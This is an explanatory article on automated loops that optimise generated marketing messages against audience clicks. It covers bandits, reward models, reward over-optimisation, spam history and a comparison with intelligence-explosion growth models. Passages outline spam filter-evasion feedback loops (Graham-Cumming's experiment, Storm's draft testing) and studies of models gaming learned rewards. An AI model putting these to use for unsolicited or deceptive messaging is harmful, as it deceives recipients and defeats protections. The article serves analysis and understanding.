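# Automated optimisation of generated messages against audience response, and the risk of self-improving spam

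## How a message-optimising feedback loop works

A message-optimising feedback loop sends messages, measures how people respond, and uses the measurements to change what it sends next. Advertisers, publishers and political campaigns have run such loops by hand for years. In the usual advertising cycle, as described in *TextBO* (Kang and Yoganarasimhan, 2025), an agency takes weeks to write a set of ads, testing takes days or weeks more, and a manager then decides, often by intuition, what the results mean for the next set. A large language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce new text, can now do the writing and much of the analysis. The loop is closed when the measured results change the next output without a person having to apply them. The phrase "self-improving spam" expresses the worry that someone will use a closed loop to optimise unsolicited messages.

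For example, a promoter might want people to read a newsletter. Software writes ten subject lines, sends each one to a thousand addresses, counts how many recipients open the email, and uses the counts to write ten more.

### The five parts

The generator is the model that writes the subject lines. It needs instructions (a prompt) and some facts about the newsletter. Writing the lines takes little effort. Kang and Yoganarasimhan argue that the bottleneck has moved to evaluation, because finding out whether an ad works still takes real people and time.

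Delivering the messages to those people requires addresses, a means of sending, and a good enough reputation with mail providers that the messages reach an inbox.

The response signal is whatever recipient behaviour the system counts, such as opens, clicks, replies, sign-ups or purchases. The system usually records an open when the recipient's mail program fetches a remote image from the sender's server. The standard measure for clicks is click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times a message was shown or delivered. In Arc XP's *How Does Content Testing Select a Winner?*, a guide to a headline-testing tool, a version with 50 clicks from 100 showings has a rate of 0.5, and one with 40 clicks from 50 showings has a rate of 0.8. The promoter's open rate is calculated the same way, using opens instead of clicks.

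Promoters ultimately want conversions, meaning subscriptions or sales, rather than opens or clicks. But conversions are rare, so measurements of them are noisy. For this reason, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) chose click-through rate as their training target in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, while acknowledging that it is a proxy.

Attribution identifies the message that caused a response. Suppose a promoter sends one subject line to loyal readers on Monday morning and another to strangers on Saturday night. If the Monday line gets more responses, the promoter can't tell whether the wording, the audience or the timing made the difference. An A/B test avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to different versions and comparing their responses. Past data can also mislead, because audience, season and placement shift the baseline from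 one campaign to the next. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only comparisons within the same past experiment.

Finally, the update changes the next round of messages. It needs a rule for turning response counts into a change, and enough responses to distinguish a better message from one that did well by chance.

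### Four kinds of update

The shallowest update chooses among fixed versions. The promoter's ten lines stay as they are and only their shares of the traffic change. Yahoo's front page used to do this in two steps, according to *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (2019): show every headline equally often for a set period, then give all later traffic to the winner. The paper proposes a bandit algorithm instead, a method that tests several versions at once and moves traffic towards those doing better as it goes. (The name comes from slot machines with unknown payouts.)

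Thompson sampling, a common bandit method, keeps a range of plausible true open rates for each subject line, which narrows as data accumulate. Before each new email, it draws one value at random from every range and sends the line with the highest draw. If, after a thousand sends each, line A has 240 opens, line B has 230 and line C has 150, A and B will share nearly all the traffic until one pulls ahead, and C will almost never go out. Parse.ly's *How Headline Testing works* describes a commercial product that does this with up to ten headlines. The loop doesn't write new headlines, so it can do no better than the best one it is given.

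The next kind rewrites the instructions or strategy notes that the generator reads, while the model itself stays frozen. After the first round, the software might add a note that lines with a concrete figure did better than lines with a question, and the generator follows that note when it writes the next ten lines. Kang and Yoganarasimhan describe a more elaborate version. A second model, the critic, reads all past attempts with their scores and summarises what has worked. It proposes several edits to the current prompt, the generator produces a candidate from each edited prompt, and the critic picks the candidate it predicts will do best. After a few such steps, the system evaluates the surviving candidate once and adds the score to the history. According to the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a frozen model's improvement is limited by its existing parameters and the amount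 of text it can read at once.

A deeper update retrains a reward model, which is trained on past responses to predict how well a new message will do and filters the generator's drafts before they are sent. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model built at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, as part of a system similar to the promoter's. Nextdoor emails users a single post from their area. For each post, one group of users received a subject line made from the post's opening words, and another group received one written by ChatGPT. If one line's click-through rate beat the other's by roughly a tenth or more, the pair became a training example. Nextdoor trained a small model on about 50,000 such pairs to score subject lines, and it picked the real winner about 67% of the time. Nextdoor then sent the higher-scoring line.

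Many reward models learn from pairs through the Bradley-Terry formula. The model gives each message a score *s*, and the probability that message A beats message B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Two messages with equal scores have even predicted odds of winning, and if message A scores 0.3 higher than message B, A is predicted to win about 57% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted odds fit the recorded winners.

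The deepest update retrains the generator's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes. Jiang and colleagues did this at Meta with a model called AdLlama, which suggests variations on an advertiser's text. They first trained a reward model on pairs of past Facebook ads that differed only in wording. Then the generator wrote ad texts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (one that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely) adjusted the generator to maximise, on average,

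reward − β × (drift from the reference model) − α × (length of the text).

The drift penalty keeps the generator's text from moving too far from ordinary language to get a high score. The length penalty keeps the model from writing texts that are too long, as it did without the penalty. The constants β and α set how much each penalty counts.

AdLlama learned offline in a single round from a fixed record of past results. Jiang and colleagues name online learning, in which the system would keep updating on the results of its own outputs, as a possible next step. Others have moved in that direction. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) trains a generator to beat the click-through rate of the human-written text for the same item. *RELATE* (2026) adds conversion rate to the reward, so it has to handle sparse and delayed feedback. Retraining the generator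 does not always help much. When Zeng and colleagues tried it, the average reward score rose by only 0.4%, and they went back to filtering the output of an unmodified ChatGPT.

Working systems combine these updates. Lee and colleagues prompt a frozen generator for five drafts, rank them with a reward model, give the generator the ranking, prompt it for five more, and rank all ten. A bandit algorithm then tests the best drafts on real recipients.

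Only the last two kinds of update, to the reward model and to the generator, retrain a model. A bandit changes a traffic split, and rewriting the notes changes a piece of text. Yet "self-improving" can cover all four. Kang and Yoganarasimhan use the term for automated systems that keep updating themselves on new data, including those that only edit their own prompts. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) is broader and counts changes to an agent's model, context, tools or architecture. A headline bandit qualifies only in the sense that its results improve with use. The label is therefore a poor guide to how a system works. It also differs from recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own ability to make further improvements.

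### Where people come in

A person can approve messages before they go out, approve updates before they take effect, or set the goal and budget within which the loop runs. A human gate is a point where the loop stops until a person approves. A loop may have a gate for messages, for updates, for both or for neither.

The systems above differ in how much they automate. At Meta, people reviewed the emails that Lee and colleagues tested, and the bandit then moved traffic among the approved ones. AdLlama only suggests text. The advertiser can edit or ignore the suggestions, and must select a text before anyone sees it. Nextdoor's reward model selected the subject line that users received. The company's software also automatically compared the model's predictions with fresh clicks every day, and a drop in accuracy of more than 10% triggered retraining. But engineers still wrote the prompt, capped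 the length and decided whether to replace the generator.

In all of these cases, people set the goal. In *Explaining AI marketing*, Rijo (2026) treats this as the field's defining arrangement, in which the marketer supplies an objective, a budget and some constraints, and software decides the details.

The meaning and risks of "without human oversight" therefore depend on which role no human fills. A promoter who reads every subject line but lets the system rewrite its strategy notes unchecked will catch a false claim in a single line, but may still miss a gradual shift towards alarmist wording over forty lines. If the promoter checks the notes each week but not the lines, a bad line can reach a thousand people before anyone has checked it. A promoter who does neither has still chosen opens as the target. That choice matters a lot because a loop can optimise a proxy so far that the true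 outcome stops improving or gets worse (over-optimisation).

### Spam, wanted mail and fraud

Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes blocklists of spam sources, defines spam as unsolicited bulk email. An email is unsolicited if the recipient has given no verifiable permission for it, and bulk if it is one of many with substantively identical content. Both conditions must hold, so a sales enquiry to one stranger is not spam, and neither is a newsletter to fifty thousand subscribers. Spamhaus's test is "consent, not content", so even an offer of a free lunch is spam if it is sent in bulk without permission.

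It can be hard for an outsider to tell whether someone consented to receive a message. Brunton's history *Spam* (2013) describes how the researchers Cormack and Lynam tried to sort the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. Their definition of spam required that the sender have no current relationship with the recipient. They marked betting pools, stock tips and religious mailings as spam, but later suspected that many of these were messages between colleagues.

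A broader working definition of spam is unsolicited or unwanted messages sent in bulk for the sender's benefit. The breadth is useful because the older wording is a poor fit for generated messages. If a model writes a different email for each recipient, no two are identical, but it would be odd to exclude them for that reason when the sender, the purpose and the lack of permission are the same throughout.

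None of the five parts of the loop depends on the recipients' consent, and a click counts as success whatever the message is for. A promoter who sends the messages to subscribers is doing ordinary marketing, but the same code sends spam if the list was bought. If the link leads to a fake login page, the messages are phishing, which is fraud by messages that imitate a trusted sender.

Spammers shared machinery in this way long before language models. For *On the Spam Campaign Trail*, Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent bulk email, and collected 16,977 of its message templates in late 2007 and early 2008. About 22% advertised drugs, 11% promoted stocks, 1% were phishing, and another 22% tried to infect more computers. Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues add in *The Underground Economy of Spam* that criminal groups often rent such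 botnets.

### From filter-dodging and headline tests to language models

In 1978 the Digital Equipment Corporation advertised a new computer to about 400 users of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1994 two lawyers posted an advertisement for immigration services to more than 6,000 online discussion groups. Spam then grew until statistical filters changed its economics. A Bayesian filter estimates how likely a message is to be spam from the words in it, and learns from each correction. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that by August 2003 he was seeing spam designed to get past such filters, though his own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam.

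Spammers responded to the filters with what Brunton calls litspam, messages that software assembled from fragments of novels and poems. Some contained no link and were sent as probes, in many variations, to see which bounced and which got through. The filters had also made honest sales pitches a liability, and so few messages arrived that each success had to earn more. Fraud could bring in thousands of dollars, compared with the five or ten that a sale had earned.

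The programmer John Graham-Cumming built an experimental loop of this kind in 2004. He added random words to a short spam message and hid a remote image in it to tell when a copy had arrived. He used each arrival to train a second filter on the words that had worked. After sending 10,000 messages to a single recipient, he had a small set of words that could get spam past the recipient's filter. The experiment had all five parts of the loop, with a random word picker as the generator and a filter in place of a human audience. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, judged the attack workable but impractical, and noted that blocking remote images defeats it because the sender then gets no feedback.

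A few years later, Storm used feedback on a large scale but for a narrower purpose. Its machines reported which addresses had accepted mail (about one in six), so its operators could prune their lists. Kreibich and colleagues also found a template sent to just four addresses, and a modified version sent to the same four a few hours later. They guessed that the operator was testing drafts against the big providers' filters.

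Publishers were meanwhile learning to optimise for human readers. The American site Upworthy ran 32,487 randomised tests of headlines and images between January 2013 and April 2015, typically with four or five versions per test. Editors chose the winner each time, according to *The Upworthy Research Archive*, so the loop depended on people. It was still effective, and Upworthy and its contemporaries arrived at the style now known as clickbait. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* recounts that Facebook changed its recommendation algorithm in November 2016 to curb it. By then the Washington Post had automated the choice of versions. In February 2016 it launched Bandito, a tool that optimises headlines, images and teaser text on its website (Kaufman, 2016, *Washington Post Introduces In-House Tool to Optimize Content*).

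Automating the writing took longer. According to the survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023), researchers began in 2019 to train ad-writing models with predicted click-through rate as the reward. Once good general-purpose language models were available, developers no longer had to build an ad-writing model from scratch. Nextdoor was using its subject-line system by 2023, and Meta released the first version of its ad-text tool that November. In February 2024, Google finished adding generative models to its own ad-text tool for English-language advertisers in the United States and Britain. Rijo reports that Google's tool now refreshes its texts at least every 48 hours and shows a machine-written version only when it predicts that the version will outperform the advertiser's.

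## How fast a system can learn from clicks and replies

The promoter can use a short formula to calculate, before sending anything, how many recipients a loop needs to distinguish a better message from one that did well by chance.

### How many recipients a comparison needs

Suppose two versions of an email have true click rates p₁ and p₂, and each goes to n people picked at random. The usual approximation for the n required is

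n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The term in square brackets measures the chance variation in the two counts, and the denominator contains the gap between the true rates. The z values depend on the error rates the tester accepts. By convention, testers accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists (z_α = 1.96, two-sided) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (z_β = 0.84), which makes the first factor 7.85.

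For click rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, the bracket is 0.061 and the squared gap is 0.000009, so n is about 53,000. The promoter needs about 106,000 addresses across both versions to confirm this one-tenth improvement. An improvement half that size needs about four times as many, because the formula squares the gap. The earlier example's thousand recipients per subject line are just enough to separate a 20% open rate from 25%. With a 3% click rate, they can reliably detect only a rise to about 5.5% or more. Even if all ten subject lines are equally good, one will still come top by chance.

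Sales are much rarer than clicks. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured both rates for real spam. The researchers infiltrated part of the Storm botnet and changed the links in its pharmacy messages to lead to a harmless replica of the shop. The replica failed at checkout, and they counted each attempt to pay as a sale. Over 26 days, 347,590,389 messages brought 10,522 visits and 28 sales, or one sale per 12.4 million messages. Putting these rates into the formula gives the lower rows of this table.

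| Difference to detect | Recipients per version |
|---|---|
| Open rate of 25% against 20% | 1,100 |
| Click rate of 3.3% against 3.0% | 53,000 |
| Doubling of Storm's visit rate | 780,000 |
| Doubling of Storm's sales rate | 292 million |
| One-tenth rise in Storm's sales rate | 20 billion |

At the retail price that Kanich and colleagues cite for spam delivery, a little under $80 per million messages, a test able to detect a doubling of sales would cost about $47,000 and bring in about 70 sales at just under $100 each. The researchers suspected that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so didn't pay retail. Even for the operators, a test able to detect a 10% rise would be out of reach. The researchers estimated that they saw about 1.5% of the network, which would put the whole campaign near 23 billion messages. At the campaign's sending rate, the entire botnet would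 need more than six weeks for one comparison.

Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their rates to other campaigns, and a newsletter that people want will get far higher rates. But even a shop that sells to one recipient in 1,000 needs to send each version to 1.6 million people to detect a 10% rise in sales, from 1 to 1.1 per 1,000 recipients.

Loops train on clicks because clicks are much more common than sales. Storm's pharmacy messages produced 376 visits for every sale, so a test of visits needs roughly 1/376 as many messages to detect the same proportional change. But clicks vary in value. In two other Storm campaigns, which offered a fake postcard program, about one visitor in 12 ran the program. The comparison is loose, since running a free program is a smaller step than paying, but a system that counts only visits would treat all these visitors alike. It could move steadily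 towards messages that attract curious people and put off buyers. The sender would struggle to notice, because it would take about 585 million messages per version to detect that a new version had halved Storm's sales.

### Learning while sending

A fixed A/B test of two versions sends half its traffic to the worse one until the test ends. Thompson sampling, the bandit method described earlier, reduces that waste. According to *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025), Thompson devised the method in 1933 for medical trials, where doctors want to treat patients well while learning which treatment works.

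*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) sets out the procedure for yes-or-no outcomes. The software stores two numbers for each version, α and β, which both start at 1. Each opened email adds 1 to α, and each ignored email adds 1 to β. The two numbers define a beta distribution, a curve over the possible open rates with its mean at α / (α + β).

Suppose line A has had 3 opens from 10 emails and line B has had 2 from 10. A's numbers are (4, 8), with a mean of 33%, and B's are (3, 9), with a mean of 25%. If the random draws for the next email are 29% for A and 34% for B, the software sends B. If the recipient ignores the email, B's numbers become (3, 10), and its chance of getting the higher draw falls from 32% to 28%. Each figure is also the probability, on the evidence so far, that B is the better line, so the software reduces B's share of emails only as fast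 as the evidence against B builds up.

A simpler alternative is to always send the line with the best average so far, but this can mean giving up on a line that might be better. In an example from Russo and colleagues, one line has succeeded 600 times in 1,000, another 400 times in 1,000, and a third twice in five tries. A system that follows the simpler rule will almost certainly never try the third line again. Thompson sampling chooses the three with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, because the third line could still be the best after only five tries, while the second almost certainly isn't after 1,000.

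Thompson sampling is still subject to the sample-size formula, so two lines with click rates of 3.0% and 3.3% remain hard to tell apart, although sending the worse one loses few clicks. The bigger problem for a mailing list is the start, when a bandit has no information about any version and may use much of its traffic to gather some.

Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*, tried to fill that gap with a language model's predictions. They used 17,681 headline tests from Upworthy, covering 77,245 headlines shown a total of 277 million times. A model trained on part of the data picked the winning headline in 46.9% of the held-out tests, compared with 33% for random guessing. When simply asked to choose, GPT-4 was right at most 40% of the time. People shown pairs of headlines with clearly different results did no better than chance.

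LOLA treats each prediction as if it were 1,000 past showings. Its bandit shows the headline with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the observed click rate plus a margin that shrinks as data accumulate. LOLA calculates this estimate with and without the imaginary showings and uses the lower result, so an inflated prediction cannot keep a bad headline in circulation for long. A version that used Thompson sampling instead did worse. The table shows how many more clicks LOLA got than three alternatives.

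| Showings per headline | Against the bandit alone | Against the prediction alone | Against an A/B test, then the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.0% | 0.1% | 8.7% |
| 400 | 4.0% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 5.0% | 5.1% |

The prediction helps most when traffic is scarce, and its advantage shrinks as real clicks come in. The gains are modest and come from choosing among headlines that people had already written. The language model also did not learn during the run.

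Ye and colleagues simulated clicks instead of showing headlines to readers, taking each headline's recorded click rate as its true rate. This method can compare rules for dividing traffic because it tests every rule on the same headlines and rates, but it cannot show how readers would respond to a headline that Upworthy never ran, or how they would react as the system changed what they saw. The recorded rates are also noisy. Upworthy did not calculate sample sizes in advance, and the median version had 3,117 showings. At the average click rate of 1.35%, that gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 1.8%. Because the simulation treats this chance variation as real differences between headlines, it probably overstates what a bandit gains by finding the winner.

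### What more drafts can add

A language model can write extra drafts for almost no money, but each one adds less to the expected click rate of the best draft. Suppose click rates across drafts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The best of 10 drafts will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 40 about 2.2, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. If the mean is 3% and the standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points, those drafts will have average click rates of about 3.5%, 3.6% and 4.0%. Increasing the number of drafts from 10 to 1,000 therefore adds about half a percentage point, roughly the same gain as the first 10 drafts gave.

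The bell curve is an assumption. Generating many drafts would help more if the generator occasionally wrote something far outside its usual range, and less if most of its thousand drafts were paraphrases of each other.

The sender also has to find the best draft. Testing 1,000 drafts on 53,000 people each would take 53 million recipients, so a reward model has to do most of the choosing, and its scores contain errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which the score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise:

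expected true gain = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If noise varies as much as quality does, half of the apparent gain is real. The best-scoring of 10 drafts is then about 1.1 standard deviations better than average in quality, compared with 1.5 if there were no noise. For the best-scoring of 1,000 drafts, the figures are about 2.3 and 3.2.

### Pushing a predicted score too far

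With noise of this simple kind, a higher score still means a better message on average. But in experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality eventually fell. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human taste and trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of texts. They then optimised text against the smaller models. Both scores rose at first, but beyond some point the stand-in's score fell while the smaller model's kept rising.

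When the system picked the best of n drafts, the true score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected text has moved from what the generator would normally write. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and are unrelated to the α and β of Thompson sampling. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Picking from more drafts raises d slowly, from about 1.2 with 10 drafts to 2.4 with 1,000. Reinforcement learning can raise d much further, because each training step starts from the generator as altered by the previous steps.

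Simple noise cannot produce this decline, so the smaller models must also have made other errors. One plausible kind arises when optimisation produces text unlike anything in the training data. For example, if mildly urgent subject lines did well in the past, a reward model may give its highest score to an extremely urgent one that real readers would delete.

More data delays the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models in these experiments were barely better than chance. Nextdoor's 50,000 pairs are well above that number, although click data are noisier than the labels Gao and colleagues used. A drift penalty like AdLlama's may help less than expected. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, it acted like stopping the training early and gave no better result for a given amount of drift, though they caution that this may depend on their settings.

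Removing the reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train the generator directly on preferences. Correcting for length didn't fix it and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

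√(min{log M, K})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Extra optimisation is useless or harmful once K passes log M, and extra data don't help a system that barely optimises. The paper compares the process to picking the best of many draws from a bell curve, so returns diminish with more data as they do with more drafts. The experiments ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase that raises √(log M) by only about 40%. √(log M) fitted the results very closely, though log M fitted almost as well in several settings. The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to the data.

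All three works used a model as the judge, and a model's preferences stay fixed. Real readers may tire or adapt, so the decline could come sooner with them. Meta has measured a loss from repeated refinement on real users (see the section on randomised tests).

### Misleading and late signals

The calculations so far assume that every recorded click comes from a person. Some mail services fetch a message's images in advance, which records an open even if nobody looks at the email. Security scanners follow links to check where they lead, which records a click.

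In the Storm study, such automated visitors made 87% of the requests to the pharmacy site, not counting requests for images. Each link carried its own identifier, so Kanich and colleagues could filter out these visitors by, for example, excluding any address that used several identifiers. They also excluded visitors that neither ran scripts nor loaded images. No automated visitor tried to buy anything, so sales were a cleaner signal than clicks, though rarer.

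If scanners add two percentage points to the click rate of every version, true rates of 3.0% and 3.3% become 5.0% and 5.3%, and the test needs about 85,000 recipients per version instead of 53,000. A larger sample doesn't correct the error if scanners click more often on one version, perhaps because its wording looks suspicious. The loop would then learn to write messages that attract scanners.

Spam filters distort the signal in a similar way. Mail servers accepted only about 24% of Storm's pharmacy messages, and almost none of the researchers' test copies reached an inbox at the big webmail providers. A version that gets more clicks may just have got past more filters. The response to an unsolicited campaign therefore reflects both persuasion and filter evasion, and a system that measures only clicks will optimise the two together.

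Late responses can also mislead the system. Most visitors to the pharmacy site came within a day of the message going out, but 10% of the clicks came between a week and a month later. A bandit that updates every hour counts those late visitors as failures, so it favours lines that get quick clicks over lines that get more clicks in the end. Waiting for late clicks reduces this error but slows learning. A promoter who waits a week between rounds gets 52 rounds a year, and with a list of 100,000 people, each round is slightly too small for even one test of 3.3% against 3.0%.

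Recipients also get tired of messages that once worked well. Suppose a subject line has a 30% open rate over its first 10,000 emails, then its true rate falls to 20% while a rival's stays at 25%. A system that relies on the overall average will keep choosing the first line for another 10,000 emails. It can adapt faster by giving old results less weight, but then it has less data for every comparison.

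### Audiences that the loop changes

Fatigue is part of a broader problem, which is that the loop changes the people it learns from. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change a system causes in its own inputs. For a mailing list, this can be a change in who is on the list or in what they respond to.

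Suppose 5,000 of the promoter's subscribers open 30% of emails and another 5,000 open 10%. An email then gets 2,000 opens on average, a rate of 20%. The loop switches to alarmist subject lines, which raise the first group's open rate to 32% but lead 3,000 people in the second to unsubscribe. The next email gets 1,800 opens from 7,000 people, so the open rate rises to 26% even though the number of readers has fallen by a tenth. The promoter could detect this by keeping a random group of subscribers on the old style and counting opens per original subscriber.

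A system that optimises only its next result has no incentive to change its audience. Krueger and colleagues showed how such an incentive can appear when a second process selects among several learning systems. They simulated a news site where showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. In one condition, 20 recommenders ran in parallel, and every ten steps copies of the best fifth replaced the worst fifth. Some recommenders happened to make their audience more predictable, which improved their later accuracy, so the selection favoured them.

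On a simulated news site, recommenders trained by copying the settings of the most successful ones became accurate sooner than those trained without this selection, and both their user base and its interests changed faster. The effect appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. The audience's reactions were built into the simulation, so it cannot show how large the effect is among real readers. But a marketer who runs several loops and copies the settings of the most successful one is doing the same kind of selection. Rotating the recommenders among different audiences had worked as a remedy in simpler tests, but it failed on the simulated news site.

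Retraining on the new audience does not necessarily put things right. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose predictions change the data that they later meet. If a model with settings θ produces an audience D(θ), its real error is its error on that audience:

PR(θ) = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

The usual practice is to deploy a model, collect the new data, retrain and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and the audience reacts only mildly to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. The guarantee does not cover large neural networks, because their loss functions are not bowl-shaped.

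Even a loop that settles may lead to a poor outcome. At a stable point, the model is the best one for the audience it has produced, but a different model might have produced a better audience. After the alarmist lines have driven off the 3,000 subscribers, a reward model trained on those who remain will correctly predict that alarmist lines do best with them. Each retraining will confirm this, because the data no longer include the people who would have kept reading a calmer newsletter.

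## Comparison with recursive self-improvement

The phrase "self-improving" suggests that each improvement makes the next one easier.

### The intelligence explosion and returns on reinvestment

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and described the first ultraintelligent machine as the "last invention that man need ever make".

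This argument leaves open how much better each successor would be. Yudkowsky (2013) made that the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asking how much extra thinking ability an AI gets back if it spends its thinking on improving its own hardware or algorithms. He introduces the question with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones (the multiplication factor, k), so the neutron count doubled every two minutes. If k had been below 1, the count would have levelled off.

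Yudkowsky argues that if each gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, k is below 1 and self-improvement fizzles out. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, and if k is well above 1, there is an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky expects the explosion, partly because natural selection does not seem to have needed ten times as long for each further step in human intelligence, even though it could not use the brains it had already produced to design better ones. An AI could use each improvement to help find the next.

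But a system that starts out too weak will stall without outside help. Yudkowsky's example is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Running it on itself makes it faster, but it still applies only the same optimisations, so repeating the process soon achieves nothing.

### A simple growth model

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines a common way to put this into mathematics:

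dC/dt = a·C^r

C is the system's capability, dC/dt is how fast it is improving, and a scales that rate. The exponent r measures the returns. If r is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast. Under this formula, each doubling of C takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long four successive doublings take if the first takes 10 weeks.

| r | Weeks per doubling | Growth |
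|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 20, 40, 80 | Linear |
| 0.5 | 10, 14, 20, 28 | Between linear and exponential |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 10, 7, 5, 3.5 | Faster than exponential |

The pile, with its constant k just above 1, corresponds to r = 1. When r is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising. At r = 1.5, the doubling times add up to 34 weeks, so the formula gives infinite capability by then. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, because some limit would intervene first. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise predicts that friction will turn such growth into an S-shaped curve. When r is below 1, improvement continues but the growth rate falls. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes this slowdown to ideas getting harder to find.

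Ord adds another limit, the generation time, which is how long each round of improvement takes. The formula treats every gain as available at once, but real systems improve in rounds. If a round can't get shorter than some minimum, only a finite number fit into a year, and capability stays finite however large the gain in each round. A message loop has such a minimum because it has to wait for people to click, and faster computers will not shorten that wait.

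### What feeds back in a message loop

In a message loop, C could stand for either the quality of the messages or the system's ability to find better ones. Recursive self-improvement concerns the second, a usage that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to early work by Yudkowsky. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "improver" for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes.

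The promoter's system for improving messages consists of the generator, the test on recipients and the update rule. A subject line with a high open rate is an output of that system. It may serve as an example in the next prompt, but it can't write, test or choose messages.

Better messages do make further testing easier in one way, because each comparison needs fewer recipients when the click rate is higher. By the sample-size formula, distinguishing a click rate of 6.6% from 6.0% takes about 26,000 recipients per version, half as many as distinguishing 3.3% from 3.0%. If 10% relative improvements were always equally easy to find, this effect alone would put r at 2, because doubling the click rate would allow twice as many tests with the same number of recipients, and each success would add twice as many percentage points.

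But better drafts get rarer. In the earlier bell curve of drafts, with a mean click rate of 3% and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, about one draft in 6 beats the mean by a tenth. One in 56 improves on that by another tenth, one in 2,100 reaches a third such step, and fewer than one in 500,000 reaches a fourth. Each step makes the next test only about a tenth smaller. A loop with a fixed generator therefore slows down sharply as its message improves.

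The loop needs more traffic, more accurate measurement or a better source of drafts to keep up its pace. In a similar dispute about AI research, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. If it can't, adding AI researchers soon stops helping. The paper's baseline model suggests that thinking can substitute well for computing power, but its model of experiments at the frontier suggests otherwise. Recipients are the scarce input in a message loop. A reward model can replace some of them, but it has to learn from real recipients' responses.

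### Revenue that buys more traffic

A promoter whose loop makes money can buy more recipients and more computing power. Suppose the promoter pays $1 per 1,000 emails, including computing, earns $1.50 per 1,000 that reach an inbox, and spends all the revenue on the next week's sending. The first 100,000 emails cost $100 and bring in almost $150, which pays for almost 150,000 more. The return on each dollar corresponds to k, and as long as it stays at 1.5, volume grows exponentially.

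Now add two limits. The list has 4 million addresses, and each gets at most one email a week. Filters also block more of the mail as volume rises, from 1% at 100,000 emails a week to 10% at 1 million and 40% at 4 million. Since $1 buys 1,000 emails,

next week's volume = volume × revenue per 1,000 × (1 − volume / 10 million)

up to the limit of 4 million. The table gives the weekly volume in millions of emails for two cases. In one, the messages never improve. In the other, the loop raises revenue per delivered email by 2% every week.

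| Week | Messages never improve | Revenue per email rises 2% a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 2.47 | 4.00 |
| 15 | 3.29 | 4.00 |
| 20 | 3.33 | 4.00 |

Without better messages, volume levels off at 3.33 million. At that volume, filters block a third of the mail, and each dollar spent brings back one dollar. Better messages make sending profitable at higher volumes, so the loop reaches the whole list in about ten weeks. After that, improvements add profit but no more traffic from this list. The promoter could buy other lists, but strangers will probably respond less often than subscribers and complain more.

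For a few weeks, then, the revenue route looks like an explosion. It also gives the loop about 40 times as much traffic, enough to run 40 times as many tests or to detect differences about a sixth as large. But the updating method stays the same, and testing capacity stops increasing when traffic stops growing.

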